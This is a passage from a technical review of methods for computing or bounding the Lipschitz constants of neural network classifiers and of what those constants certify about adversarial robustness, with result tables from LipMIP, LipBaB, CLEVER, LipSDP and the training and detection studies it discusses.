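Fast-Lip's bound was 1.6 times the exact constant on the small balls, but almost five times on the whole cube, where many more neurons can be either active or inactive. LipSDP's bound doesn't take the ball into account, so it was looser than Fast-Lip's on the small balls, but it was much tighter on the cube.

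The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and SeqLip. Both give l2 constants, which Jordan and Dimakis multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs (28 for MNIST) to get l∞ bounds. They describe using the same factor for l1 perturbations, where LipSDP's bound was more than 160 times too high. But the factor is unnecessary there, because the largest entry of a gradient never exceeds its l2 norm. Without it, LipSDP's bound would have been about six times too high.

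Errors also grew with training and width. When Jordan and Dimakis widened a small network with two inputs, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the faster methods' estimates moved steadily further from it. A rising bound is therefore weak evidence that the network has become less stable.

LipMIP also compares a single constant for all rival classes with a separate constant for the lead over each rival. On networks with 100 classes and three hidden layers of 40 neurons, computing the separate constants took 98 seconds on average. The single constant took 6 seconds to compute but was nearly five times as large, so it certifies a much smaller radius.

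### Later exact methods

*LipBaB* (2021) introduced an exact branch-and-bound algorithm of the same name that works for ReLU networks in any lp norm. The algorithm bounds the constant on the whole region, splits the region where a neuron switches on or off, and bounds each part again. It always splits the part with the highest bound and discards any part whose bound is no higher than a slope already found elsewhere.

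For the function g above, treating the two derivatives as independent gives slopes from −2 to 1, so the first bound is 2. The algorithm then splits at x = 0. On the left half, both ReLUs are off, so the slope is 0 and no further split is needed. On the right half, the first ReLU is on, so the slope lies between −1 and 1 and the bound falls to 1. After a second split at x = 0.5, the slopes are exactly 1 and −1, so the algorithm can stop.

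*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extended LipBaB to all continuous piecewise linear networks, including those with max-pooling or MaxMin, an activation that sorts values in pairs. On four ReLU networks, its constants matched LipBaB's to more than ten decimal places. The algorithm can compute local or global constants, and stopping it early gives both a lower and an upper bound.

It remains limited to very small networks. The following results are global l2 constants for networks trained on tables of data about abalone, wine and bicycle hire:

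| Data and hidden layers | Activation | Product of norms | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 minutes |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, 24 and 24 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 minutes |
| Wine, 24 and 24 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.19 | – | Unfinished after 12 hours |
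| Bicycles, 20, 16 and 8 | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |
| Bicycles, 20, 16 and 8 | MaxMin | 13,145 | 9,946 | – | Unfinished after 24 hours |

LipSDP's bound was almost exact on one network and nearly twice the true constant on another. On the ReLU network for bicycle hire, it returned an upper bound of 5,895, far below the exact constant of 10,802, and Splittgerber reports that the other versions of LipSDP did not converge on that network. On the smaller wine network, the version that should give the tightest bound returned 1.30, also below the exact constant. A certified method guarantees an upper bound only if its numerical solver works correctly.

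Restricting the inputs makes the exact calculation much faster. For the larger MaxMin network on the wine data, limiting every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time from over six minutes to five seconds, while the constant fell only from 4.23 to 3.32.

### What sampling can miss

Sampling works on networks of any size, provided software can compute their gradients, but the steepest sampled slope may be lower than the exact constant. On the smaller wine network with ReLU, Splittgerber evaluated the slope at five million grid points and found a maximum of 1.677, within 4% of the exact 1.74. On the larger MaxMin network, the same number of points gave a maximum of 1.629, less than half the exact global constant of 4.23.

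The problem gets worse with more input dimensions because a steep region can fill a tiny part of the ball. Suppose that, within an l∞ ball, a network is steep only when 20 particular pixels all lie in the upper half of their ranges. This region fills 1/2²⁰ of the ball, about a millionth. Half a million random samples would miss it about 60% of the time.

CLEVER tries to correct for this by extrapolation. It draws many batches of random points and records the largest gradient norm in each. According to extreme value theory, maxima of a bounded quantity tend to follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits this distribution to the maxima, takes the distribution's upper end as the local constant, and divides the lead by that constant. The method runs on large ImageNet classifiers, and Weng and colleagues report that its scores agree well with the sizes of perturbations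 found by strong attacks.

In Jordan and Dimakis's MNIST test, CLEVER's estimate of the local Lipschitz constant was 37% too low, even with 512,000 gradients per ball. Taking the largest of 1,000 gradients gave an estimate 42% too low. When the constant is 37% too low, the claimed radius is about 1.6 times what the exact constant supports, so it may exceed the true input margin. On the artificial data, CLEVER overestimated the constant, so a user cannot tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

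Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an undefended classifier, rounding each pixel value up to one of 255 levels. This hardly changes the classifier's behaviour but makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore treats the classifier as a constant function and scores it as extremely robust.

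A staircase function has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. As the ramps get narrower, the true constant grows and a random sample becomes less likely to land on one. He also warned that computer rounding can erase gradients in ordinary networks, for instance when a sigmoid neuron's input is far out on the flat part of its curve, and that CLEVER does not detect this.

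Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works. These designers can apply the staircase when computing scores but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses the raw scores, so it isn't affected by saturation in a final layer that turns scores into probabilities.

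One test used DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two image transformations that hide gradients. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with each colour value cut from eight bits to three, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The hidden gradients therefore no longer inflated the score. An attack on the unmodified network needed perturbations of 0.206 on average.

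The reply deals with masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already conceded that such cases might be repairable. The score is still an estimated lower bound, as Weng and colleagues call it, and not a guarantee. Treating the staircase function as the identity also means that the sampled slopes are no longer those of the network that makes the decisions.

The same paper derives a second radius for networks with smooth activations. Let γ be the lead at the input, b the dual norm of its gradient there, and a an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change within the ball. The lead at distance t is then at least γ − bt − at²/2, which stays positive up to

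t = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a.

For γ = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, the second score gives a radius of 0.618. Dividing the lead by a single bound on the local constant, 1 + 2R, certifies at most 0.5, because the certified radius again can't exceed the ball's radius R. The second score is larger because it lets the slope grow with distance, as the integral used with RecurJac does, and that integral also gives 0.618 for these numbers. In practice, Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling, so the second score isn't certified either. On a seven-layer CIFAR network, it averaged 0.036 for a random wrong class, compared with 0.049 for the ordinary score and 0.264 for an attack.

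### Three different numbers for AlexNet

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how much the answer can depend on what one measures. They studied the convolutional layers of a trained AlexNet in l2 and obtained three numbers:

- The product of the layers' bounds was about 2,510.
- The largest local constant at any of 500 ImageNet images was 1.44.
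- The largest ratio of output change to input change among a million random pairs of ImageNet images was 0.00732.

Zou and colleagues computed each local constant on the linear patch containing the image. They deleted the rows and columns of neurons that were off, multiplied the remaining matrices and took the largest singular value of the product. This is the steepest slope at the image. For a ball that reaches into other patches, it is only a lower bound on the local constant, because those patches may be steeper.

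The ratio compares two photographs that are far apart, so it gives only the average slope in one direction, along the line between them. Steep rises and falls along that line can cancel. For example, the slope of the earlier function 1 + 0.1 sin(1000x) reaches 100, but its value changes by at most 0.2 between two points a distance of 1 apart. When Zou and colleagues moved away from an AlexNet image in its steepest direction, the ratio also reached the local constant only for very small steps.

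The paper's figures put the local constant at about 200 times the ratio from pairs, which is closer to two orders of magnitude than to the roughly three the paper states. The product bound is about 1,700 times the largest local constant, a difference of about three orders of magnitude.

The local constant and the ratio are both lower bounds on the global constant, so the global constant lies between 1.44 and 2,510. Zou and colleagues believe that 1.44 is nearly exact because 50 images from a single class gave the same range of values as the full sample. This is weak evidence, because sampling photographs from a dataset does not search for the input where the network's output changes fastest. Their result mainly shows that we can learn almost nothing about sensitivity to small, deliberate changes by comparing natural images.

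### Tighter certified bounds for larger networks

Shi and colleagues aimed for certified l∞ Lipschitz constants on networks too large for exact methods. They bound the Clarke Jacobian, which at a kink includes the Jacobians of the neighbouring linear pieces and all weighted averages of them. Their main idea is to treat the gradient calculation as another network and bound its nonlinear steps above and below with lines, as Fast-Lin does for the original network.

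The difficult step multiplies a derivative J from the later layers by the derivative Δ of an uncertain neuron, which lies between 0 and 1. If J has limits L < 0 < U, RecurJac says only that the product lies between L and U. Shi and colleagues use two sloping lines:

L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ JΔ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

They prove that no other pair of straight lines gives tighter bounds. For limits of −1.5 and 1.5, the lines are 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75. These lines are 1.5 apart for every J, while RecurJac's limits are 3 apart.

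Because the lines depend on J, terms can also cancel later. Suppose the slope of a network is JΔ₁ − JΔ₂, where two uncertain neurons share the same J. RecurJac bounds this slope between −3 and 3. With the lines, the slope is at most (0.5J + 0.75) − (0.5J − 0.75) = 1.5 and, by the same argument, at least −1.5. RecurJac does not capture this cancellation because it is the special case in which both lines are flat.

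If time allows, the method then tightens its bounds by branch and bound. It takes the cases with the loosest bounds and splits each into two, one where an uncertain neuron is off and one where it is on. It chooses the neuron by estimating how much error the split would remove. The user can stop at any time, and the highest bound among the remaining cases will still be valid.

On a small network with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, LipMIP and LipBaB both found the exact constant of 12.13. Shi and colleagues' method gave 12.28 before any splitting, slightly closer than RecurJac. With 64 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound was still 102.6. That is three times the product of the norms, which takes almost no time to compute. With branch and bound, Shi and colleagues proved an upper bound of 16.3 in 14 seconds.

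The following table compares the methods by the largest networks mentioned so far and the time each method took. The times come from different computers, and some are for small test networks, so they show only rough differences.

| Method | Norm | Error | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | Any lp | Too high | GoogleNet | Under 1 second on small networks |
| Sampled slopes | Any lp | Too low | AlexNet | 0.3 seconds on a small MNIST network |
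| CLEVER | Any lp | Either way | 121-layer DenseNet | 21 seconds on a small MNIST network |
| SeqLip | l2 | Either way | 3 hidden layers of 20 | 0.02 seconds |
| LipSDP | l2 | Too high, if the solver converges | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 103 seconds |
| Fast-Lip | Any lp | Too high | 6-layer CIFAR network, 2,048 neurons per layer | 2 minutes |
| RecurJac | Any lp | Too high | 10-layer fully connected CIFAR network | 10.5 seconds |
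| Shi and colleagues | l∞ | Too high | 6-layer convolutional TinyImageNet network | 137 seconds |
| LipMIP | l1, l∞ | None | 3 hidden layers of 40 | 98 seconds |
| LipBaB | Any lp | None | 2 hidden layers of 32, local | 3 seconds |
| ExLipBaB | Any lp | None | Hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8, global | 10.9 hours |

### The largest networks with useful bounds

A certified constant is useful for robustness only if it is small compared with the score margin. With a single l∞ constant L for the whole network, the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L. Certifying a change of one brightness level, 1/255, in every pixel therefore requires a margin of at least 2L/255. The last column of the table gives this margin for the average constants that Shi and colleagues proved on 100 test images, assuming that pixel values span a range of 1.

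| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 | 3.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 146 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 8,231 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 36 |
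| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 197 |

A margin of 3 is ordinary for a classifier, but margins in the hundreds are unlikely. The usual training loss is close to zero at a margin of 10, so training does little to push margins much higher. Separate constants for each pair of classes would lower the required margins somewhat.

Branch and bound helped most on the smallest of these networks, where it reduced the bound from 688 to 397 in under a minute. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branch and bound lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. Shi and colleagues skipped it on the larger networks to save time.

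The six-layer TinyImageNet network is the largest here with a certified local constant far below the product of its layers' norms, but that constant is probably still too large to guarantee that a typical image keeps its classification when pixels change by even one brightness level. Among networks with ordinary training, the largest with clearly useful local constants are four-layer MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. RecurJac's average certified radii for these networks cover changes of five or six brightness levels.

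## Whether a smaller local constant makes a classifier harder to attack

A smaller local Lipschitz constant gives a larger certified radius if the margins between the class scores stay the same. Training usually changes the margins too, so only experiments can show whether networks with smaller constants are harder to attack. Certified bounds are too loose to be useful for most networks that classify colour photographs. The main comparison therefore estimates the constants by searching for steep slopes, and measures resistance by attacking the networks.

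### How far apart the classes lie

No classifier can be both accurate and robust if images with different labels are almost identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for such images in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. For every image, they measured the l∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

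| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack size ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Two images can both be safe from perturbations of size ε if they are more than 2ε apart, and all these distances exceed 2ε. The figures exclude a handful of training images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels.

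Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow an accurate and locally smooth classifier. Suppose that any two classes lie at least 2r apart, and let Xᵢ be the set of all possible images of class i. Score each class by

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ) / r

and choose the class with the lowest score. Moving an image by some amount changes its distance to a class by at most that amount, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. An image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation smaller than r raises the first score by less than 1 and lowers the others by less than 1, so the label stays the same.

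If the CIFAR-10 images represent their classes well, r is about 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. But computing these scores requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only some of them.

A control experiment in the same paper shows that classes can be well separated even when there is nothing to learn. With random labels, the smallest distances between classes in CIFAR-10 were still 0.125 and 0.098, well above 2ε = 0.062. The theorem therefore also gives a robust classifier for these randomly labelled images, although no classifier could predict random labels for new images.

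Yang and colleagues also trained ordinary network architectures with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, one such network correctly classified 100% of the test images without an attack and 99.99% under attack. The architecture can therefore represent a robust classifier for these images, and the difficulty is finding one that also works on images outside the training set.

### Constants and accuracy under attack

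To estimate local constants, Yang and colleagues searched the l∞ ball of radius ε around each test image x for the point x′ that maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞.

They took ten gradient steps per image and averaged the results. Like other estimates from sampled slopes, these may be too low. The search also compares each point only with the centre of the ball.

They compared six kinds of training:

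- Ordinary training uses unaltered images.
- Gradient regularisation penalises a steep loss at the training images.
- Local linear regularisation penalises a loss that curves within the ball.
- Adversarial training uses attacked images.
- Robust self-training adds the loss on attacked images, with weight λ, to the loss on unaltered ones.
- TRADES adds a penalty, with weight β, on the difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy.

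The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, accuracy under a ten-step attack of size ε, and the average estimated constant L.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-10 L | Restricted ImageNet clean | Restricted ImageNet attacked | Restricted ImageNet L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 88.5% | 62.1% | 887 |
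| Local linear regularisation | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 93.4% | 52.6% | 4,796 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.1% | 39.6% | 20.7 | 92.0% | 79.2% | 452 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 84.6% | 40.9% | 23.2 | 92.1% | 79.7% | 355 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 23.8 | 91.1% | 81.4% | 394 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 92.3% | 79.9% | 2,145 |
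| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22.4 | 90.8% | 82.3% | 397 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 201 |

The ordinary networks had by far the largest constants and the lowest accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the network with the smallest constant was also the most robust. A stronger attack did not change this pattern. It usually lowered accuracy by another one to five points, though accuracy with local linear regularisation fell from 22% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

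Among the more robust networks, the constant is a much weaker predictor of accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with gradient regularisation and with TRADES at β = 1 had almost the same constant, but the TRADES network was twice as accurate under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the same TRADES setting gave more than twice the constant of gradient regularisation, yet accuracy under attack was 18 points higher.

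Across all ten CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between a small constant and high accuracy under attack is 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the seven trained with adversarial training, robust self-training or TRADES, it is only 0.11. The constant is therefore useful for telling fragile networks from fairly robust ones, but of little use for ranking the robust ones.

Training can also reduce the constant while making the classifier less accurate. On MNIST, a small network trained with TRADES at β = 6 had a constant of 2.9, compared with 8.8 after adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack was lower (93.7% versus 97.2%) because it made more errors even on unaltered images.

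### The scale of the scores

Yang and colleagues say only that they measured the constant on the "underlying function", which could mean the raw scores or the probabilities computed from them. They probably used the raw scores, because the reported constants are too large for probabilities. Two lists of probabilities differ by at most 2 in l1, so an average constant of 32,229 would require typical distances of about 0.00006 or less between x and x′, but the search on Restricted ImageNet moved in steps of 0.001.

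If the constants do come from raw scores, the comparison depends on the scale of those scores. Dividing all scores of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network by 15 would lower its constant to about 28, the same as for TRADES with β = 1, but its accuracy under attack would still be zero. Networks trained on attacked images may well have smaller scores, because large scores increase the training loss when an attack makes them wrong, so some of the drop in the constant could come from a change of scale.

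However, scale can't explain the difference in robustness. The attack changed the label of every image that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly, moving each image by at most 0.031. For each of these images, the correct class's lead over the class that replaced it must therefore have a local constant at least 1/0.031 ≈ 32 times the lead itself. Comparing this ratio across training methods would be a fairer test than comparing the constants alone, but the paper doesn't report the leads.

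### Correlation and cause

The correlation also doesn't prove that lowering the constant caused the robustness. Adversarial training trains a network to classify attacked images correctly, which could change both the constant and the leads. TRADES directly penalises changes in the output under attack, which is close to training for a small estimated constant.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an experiment with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to improve accuracy on new data. Yang and colleagues trained five networks on SVHN and five on CIFAR-10, each with and without dropout. In nine of the ten pairs, the network with the smaller constant was more accurate under attack. In the tenth, both networks scored zero. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, dropout lowered the constant from 10.2 to 5.0 and raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 62%.

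Dropout didn't always lower the constant, although the paper says in one place that it did for all methods. Dropout raised the constant from 26.2 to 31.6 when combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under attack fell slightly. These pairs are stronger evidence than the comparison between training methods, because only one part of the training changed. But each result comes from a single run, and dropout may also have changed the leads.

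Robustness also carried over poorly to new images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks lose clean accuracy because of current training methods and that the loss is avoidable. Their separation results support this for the benchmark images, but they don't show how many examples a better method would need.

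### What Lipschitz bounds can certify in principle

Huster, Chiang and Chadha had already proved a similar existence result for global constants in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018). If differently labelled examples are more than c apart, some function with constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and certifies a radius of c/2. They report that 95% of MNIST images were at least an l2 distance of 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images were at least 4.58. A Lipschitz bound could therefore in principle certify radii of about 2.0 and 2.3 for these images, much larger than any method achieved at the time.

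They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST, penalising the product of its layers' norms, but the result fell well short of this limit. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but then reduced clean accuracy and stopped improving the guarantee. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. By contrast, the adversarially trained networks of Yang and colleagues fitted the training images but failed on new ones.

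Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to functions that a ReLU network cannot represent with a small product of norms. For example, the absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the l∞ norms of the two layers are 1 and 2, so the product is 2.

They prove that no choice of weights does better. They take the slope of the network's output along a line through the input space, and add the sizes of all its changes to its absolute values at the two far ends. If the line's direction has l∞ norm 1, this total cannot exceed 2k for a network whose product of l∞ norms is k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and n corners has a total of 2n + 2, so it needs k ≥ n + 1, although its exact Lipschitz constant is 1.

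Penalising the product therefore discourages a network from reversing its slope, even where the data require it. This objection applies to the bound and the networks trained with it, so a small exact constant may still be compatible with accuracy.

Later designs remove the obstacle for |x|. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe GroupSort, an activation that sorts values within small groups. If the first layer outputs x and −x, sorting puts the larger one, |x|, in a fixed position, and the last layer selects it. Both layers then have an l∞ norm of 1. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function while keeping the same Lipschitz constant, but their result is for l∞ and does not carry over directly to l2.

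ReLU can also work if the layer adds its input to its output. For example, x + 2 ReLU(−x) equals |x|, and some layers of this form always have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that networks built from such layers can approximate any function with constant 1 on a bounded region. Both results cover only functions with a single output, and the question is still open for functions that output several class scores.

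### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Another objection is that networks with large Lipschitz constants often appear stable in use. In the MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise did almost no harm even when it was larger than successful attacks.

For example, suppose the lead is linear with gradient w, and the input is at l2 distance D from the decision boundary, so the lead is D‖w‖₂. An attacker who moves against the gradient needs a perturbation of size D to reach the boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d pixels has a typical size of σ√d, but it changes the lead by only about σ‖w‖₂, because most of the noise is at right angles to the gradient.

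With σ = D/3, the noise changes the decision only if it exceeds three standard deviations in the harmful direction, which happens about once in 740 trials. On an MNIST image with 784 pixels, this noise has a typical size of 28D/3, more than nine times the perturbation D that an attacker needs. On a 224 × 224 colour image, its typical size would be about 129D.

A network with a large local constant and a small input margin can therefore still pass a noise test. Noise within the certified radius can't change the classification, because the constant limits how much the output changes for a perturbation in any direction. A local constant is useful for judging vulnerability to deliberate attacks but is a poor predictor of the error rate under ordinary sensor noise.

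### The jump at the decision boundary

All of these constants describe the classifier's scores, but an attacker wants to change its label. The label jumps at the decision boundary, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, no classifier with more than one label can be Lipschitz in the strict sense. If the two labels are 0 and 1, then for two points a distance h apart on opposite sides of the boundary, the change in label divided by the distance is 1/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks.

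The local constant of the label is therefore 0 on any ball with a single label and infinite on any ball that crosses the boundary, so its value does not measure degrees of stability. The important quantity is the radius at which the constant jumps from 0 to infinity, which is the input margin.

One way to measure the stability of a labelling is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the label changes at 0.5, the average distance is 0.25. Unlike the Lipschitz constant of the scores, this measure is finite even when the scores jump, and it doesn't depend on their scale.

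The average distance has to be read together with accuracy. If the true label changes at 0.5 but a classifier's prediction changes at 0.9, the average distance rises to 0.41 while 40% of the labels are wrong. The average can also hide individual inputs that are very easy to attack, and computing it requires input margins, which are hard to find.

Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are trained so that the score approximates the distance to the boundary. Where a two-class score equals that distance exactly, its slope is 1 everywhere nearby, and the certified radius equals the input margin.

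### Training for a small constant

Some training methods lower a local bound by controlling which neurons can switch on or off within the ball. One approach removes neurons that stay off throughout the ball, multiplies the layers' norms, and includes the resulting bound in the training loss. In the earlier two-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the second neuron is always off within an l∞ radius of 0.2 around the input (0.5, 1). Removing it lowers the product of the norms from 4 to 2, which is the exact local constant.

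Linearity grafting instead replaces some uncertain ReLU neurons with linear functions, which have a fixed slope. Around (1, 0.5) with radius 0.5, the second neuron of the same network is uncertain, and Fast-Lip certified a radius of 0.333. Replacing that neuron with a linear function changes the output to 2x₂ and raises the certified radius to 0.5. The nearest decision change was already 0.5 away, so the entire gain comes from a tighter bound, and the network is no harder to attack than before.

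In *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the product of the layers' norms can become a tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant if training penalises it directly. The bound is usually loose, which they attribute partly to dead neurons. For example, ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)) is always 0, yet the product of its norms is a million. Instead of using ReLU, they pass each value through both sine and cosine, whose squared slopes always sum to 1, so the two functions are never flat at the same point.

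One network reached 98% accuracy on MNIST with a global Lipschitz constant between 5.5 and 6, compared with reported upper bounds of 50 to 500 for networks of similar accuracy. The lower and upper bounds on its constant are close, which is strong evidence that the upper bound is tight. The small value alone is weaker evidence of robustness, because the constant also depends on the scale of the scores. With an l2 constant of 6, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a score margin of about 4.2.

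A 1-Lipschitz network fixes the constant in advance by making every layer's constant at most 1. Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve l2 distances. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty during training pulls each matrix W towards WᵀW = I, but usually leaves it only close to orthogonal.
- A formula turns any matrix of trained parameters into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix θ, it is a rotation.
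- The training algorithm starts with orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

Because the score margins may still be tiny, these networks also need a loss that rewards large margins, as Lipschitz-margin training does.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the result on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a score margin of 10.2, but an l2 perturbation of about 0.07 changed its decision. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24, so changing its decision would take a perturbation at least three times as large.

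More training data also raises the certified accuracy of these networks. Brau and colleagues report that images from generative models have added up to 8 percentage points, and that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%. Among networks without a guarantee, they put the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 74%, reached by a network trained on 300 million generated images. They also report that no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

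Brau and colleagues also describe how a formal check of a published certifier exposed serious errors. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. They warn that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

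### Detecting attacks with the score margin

A system can also refuse inputs that might be adversarial. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive a test for this from the same relation between margin and constant. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε in l2 to an adversarial image x̂. The original class led by at least q(x) before the attack, where q is the score margin, and the new class leads by at least q(x̂) afterwards. The original class has therefore lost at least q(x) + q(x̂) relative to the new one. If the network has constant L, this loss is at most √2Lε, so

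q(x̂) ≤ √2Lε − q(x).

The system does not have access to x, but q(x) cannot be negative, so rejecting all inputs with a score margin of at most √2Lε catches every successful attack of size up to ε. This guarantee holds for any method of attack, but not for attacks larger than ε. The test also rejects clean images with small margins.

The experiment with a known global constant used SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, on CIFAR-10. All three tests in the following table caught every attack, so they differ only in the share of clean images they rejected. CRM is another classifier trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

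| l2 radius ε | New margin test on SortNet | Certified radius below ε, SortNet | Certified radius below ε, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |

The certified radius is the score margin divided by √2L, so a margin below √2Lε and a certified radius below ε are the same condition. With the same network and constant, the two tests should reject the same images, though Zhang and colleagues present the first column as an improvement over the second. The difference between the columns must come from how the experiment computed them, and the paper doesn't explain it. The paper's discussion also gives 35–41% for the new test at ε = 0.5, while its results table gives 58.5%.

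The figures still give a rough idea of current certified robustness. At an l2 radius of 0.5, between 14% and 41.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images kept a certificate on SortNet, depending on which column is right, and 4% kept one on CRM. These shares can include misclassified images, which certified accuracy excludes.

For ordinary pre-trained networks, no useful global constant is available, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one. Their basic detector attacks the incoming image z itself and obtains a point z′ within ε. It then estimates the constant as

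L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2ε),

where both margins refer to the class predicted for z, so q(z′) is negative if the label has changed. The detector rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2L′ε. Substituting L′ reduces this condition to q(z′) ≤ 0, and the estimated constant cancels out. The detector thus rejects an image exactly when its own attack changes or ties the decision.

This test makes sense even without the Lipschitz argument, because an adversarial image lies within ε of a clean image with a different label, so a good search should find a decision change nearby. A second detector also moves from z to a nearby point with a larger margin and uses that point in its estimate. If both detectors use the same z′, the second rejects every image that the basic one rejects, and sometimes more.

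The table below shows the results for the second detector. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that were both rejected and formally certified, meaning L′ was large enough for the proof to apply.

| Network and data | l2 radius ε | Attacks rejected | Clean images rejected | Attacks certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 62.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
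| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

The certified share is less useful in deployment because checking whether L′ is large enough requires the original clean image, which the researchers had but a deployed system would not. Its operators therefore cannot tell which decisions the proof covers, so they have no guarantee for any particular image the system accepts.

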